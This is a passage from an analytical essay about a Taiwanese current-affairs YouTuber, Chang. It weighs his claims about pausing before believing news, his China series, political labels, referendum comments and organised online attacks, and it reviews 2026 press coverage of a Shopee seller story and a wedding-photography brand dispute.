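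Experimental evidence supports the pause. In *Fake news, fast and slow* (2020), Bence Bago, David Rand and Gordon Pennycook asked people to judge news headlines quickly while keeping something else in mind, then again with time to think. On the second try, people believed fewer of the false headlines but no fewer of the true ones. So thinking longer made them better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious of everything.

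However, the participants were reconsidering the same headline with no new information. Chang recommends waiting longer, which helps only if someone else uses the time to find out what happened. A false report can easily attract supporters, critics and commentators who all assume it is true, and reading several of their views would not show a reader that the event never happened.

Waiting is also little use for a private decision. The following week, the same radio programme covered single-page shopping sites that advertise bargains and deliver fakes. Nobody will publish a range of opinions on one such offer before it expires, so the buyer needs to know what to check, and a list of steps is more useful here than Chang allowed.

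### China and political labels

The channel covers China in a regular series called 左邊鄰居觀察日記 ("Diary of Observing the Neighbour on the Left"), named for China's position to the left of Taiwan on a map. Chang said the series came from the team's curiosity. He thought most Taiwanese people didn't know China very well, and he liked the question of whom "the wall", China's system of internet censorship, really shuts out. He admitted that his motive was partly selfish, because he wanted to know what was going on there, and said that once the team had done the research it might as well share the results.

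黃兆徽 pointed out that nearly all of the channel's ten most popular videos were about relations between Taiwan and China, which Chang said he hadn't noticed. He thought one episode in seven was reasonable for a neighboring country that is always in the news. He limited such episodes because he considered it unhealthy to keep focusing on one subject when so much else in the world was worth discussing. The limit probably reduces the channel's views, so it is one of the more convincing examples of Chang putting an editorial principle first.

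The choice of stories within the series is more open to criticism. Chang said it features things in China that are absurd or that Taiwanese people really need to think about. Absurd stories are entertaining, but viewers who see little else of China won't learn much about ordinary life there, and the series was supposed to remedy that ignorance.

Talking about China in Taiwan also invites a political label. "Blue" stands for the Kuomintang and its allies, who generally favour closer ties with China, and "green" for the Democratic Progressive Party and others who stress Taiwan's separate identity. 黃兆徽 said that once a speaker is labelled with a colour, the other side stops listening. Chang said he wasn't afraid of labels and would talk about anything he thought important enough. He believed people from different camps did watch the channel, and that it was close to the middle of public opinion.

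He had noticed viewers commenting that they used to hold one position but now saw some point differently. Such comments are good evidence that an episode can change a viewer's mind, but they don't show how often this happens. Viewers who left because they decided the channel belonged to the wrong political camp are unlikely to come back to say so.

### Did the comments predict the referendums?

As further evidence, Chang said the comments on his referendum episodes had matched the results. He didn't say which referendums he meant or how he had compared the two. In 台灣事實查核教育基金會's account of the interview, an editor added the word "proportion" in brackets, which makes the claim about the share of comments on each side.

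In the most recent referendums at the time, held in December 2021, voters rejected four proposals, including a ban on pork containing ractopamine. Between about 47 and 49 per cent voted in favour of each. A guess of an even split would have been within three percentage points on all four, so a comment section with roughly equal sides would also have come close to the results, without showing which side would win.

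The November 2018 referendums would be a harder test. About 72 per cent of voters supported limiting marriage under the Civil Code to a man and a woman. An audience younger or more liberal than the electorate would probably have missed that result by a wide margin.

Chang invited people to look through the comments "now", months after the 2021 vote, when some of the commenters would have known the outcome. A fair test would count only comments posted before the day of the vote, count each account once, and cover every referendum episode, including any where the match was poor. The multiple-choice question at the end of each episode would make the counting fairly easy.

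Even a good match wouldn't make these self-selected commenters a sample of the electorate. Some may have been too young to vote or living abroad, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out in one vote but not in the next. The claim suggests that the comments came from more than one camp, which is most of what Chang needed to support his point about labels, but it is weak evidence that his audience resembles the country.

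### Organised attacks

Chang knew of several attacks on the channel by a "net army" (網軍), a group of accounts acting together. He didn't say who was behind them or which episodes had provoked them. His team first asks whether a complaint shows a breach of the channel's principles or could damage viewers' trust. A justified complaint can lead to a remake, whoever sent it. Otherwise, his main job is to calm his staff by telling them that he understands what is going on and that they shouldn't be too upset.

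This approach lets the team check complaints without knowing whether they come from an organised group or a sincere viewer, since either can be right or wrong. But checking takes time, and a group that can produce hundreds of complaints can keep a small team busy. Chang summed up his attitude to his audience as "everyone is on the same side" (大家都是一國), and said there was no point in trading insults.

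### From media expert to celebrity

The fact-checkers who interviewed Chang in 2022 treated him as someone with expertise to share. They were a friendly audience because they also want to teach media literacy, although 黃兆徽 pressed him on advertising and China. The coverage from 2026 is mostly celebrity news. SETN put its reports about him in its entertainment section and called him by the channel's name. The figure of 1.7 million subscribers comes from SETN's report of 29 September 2026. On the same day, the celebrity site of United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, introduced him as an influencer who had become known for analysing current affairs.

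On 7 August 2026, SETN carried a story from the magazine Mirror Weekly about a new video in which Chang described how Chinese sellers pose as local Taiwanese shops on Shopee (蝦皮), an online marketplace. According to the video, some businesses rent the sellers accounts in the names of Taiwanese people and handle payments and delivery for them.

Most of the story is about the reaction of 吳欣岱, a Taipei city council candidate for the pro-independence Taiwan Statebuilding Party (台灣基進). She wrote on Facebook that the sellers also stock popular goods in Taiwanese warehouses so they can promise same-day delivery. She warned that the goods might never have passed a Taiwanese safety inspection, and that the trade was ruining honest small shops and creating a gap in national security. She wanted Shopee to close the accounts permanently and the government to investigate.

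Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Proof that a seller had rented an account wouldn't show that the goods were unsafe, and neither fact would show a threat to national security. Mirror Weekly reported no reply from Shopee and no independent check, and didn't explain how Chang's team had learned about the service. It used the word 踢爆, "expose", which suggests an investigation, whereas Chang had described his team in 2022 as second-hand transmitters of information. A candidate's endorsement during a campaign brought the subject to more people but added no evidence for the video's claims.

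### The 韓國藝匠 dispute

Five days later, Chang was in the news over customers of 韓國藝匠, a wedding photography brand that had sold Korean-style portraits in Taiwan for years. The company had stopped operating at its Taipei premises. SETN reported on 12 August 2026 that some couples had signed contracts and paid but could no longer reach customer service, and that a few were close to the date of their shoot. SETN did not say how many customers were affected or how much they had paid in total.

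鄭玉鈞, who runs the brand, blamed major changes in the head office's support for the Taipei company and the end of a lease. The brand apologised to customers still waiting for their photographs. It said it was reviewing contracts and payment records and would make an announcement later, but it had not yet published a plan for refunds.

The brand had worked with entertainers and online creators, and some people were angry at them too. A Threads user argued that creators who had dealt with 韓國藝匠 or recommended it should explain themselves, and named 阿滴 and Chang. Chang replied sarcastically in the comments, 「我最好是有推薦過」 (roughly, "As if I ever recommended it"). He added that people who open fake accounts to badmouth others apparently don't have to take responsibility. The post later disappeared.

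SETN defended the creators, arguing that working with a brand is different from recommending it and that holding them responsible without specific evidence would be unfair. The distinction matters for Chang because he denied only recommending the brand, while SETN counted him among the creators who had worked with it. SETN didn't say what he did for the brand or when. If he had read out an advertisement for the firm, viewers could reasonably have taken it as a recommendation, but neither SETN nor the Threads user's complaint, as SETN quoted it, mentioned one.

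Even if Chang had recommended the firm, he would not have been responsible for a lease that ended later. His rules for sponsors, as he described them in 2022, cover whether the product is reasonable and the copy is honest, but not whether a firm that takes payment months in advance is likely to stay open, which these couples needed someone to check.

His reply was far less calm than he had recommended being in 2022. SETN gave no evidence that the account was fake, and a customer who had lost money might well have written the same post. But the accusation was more personal than a complaint about a biased episode, and he could answer it without asking his team to check anything.
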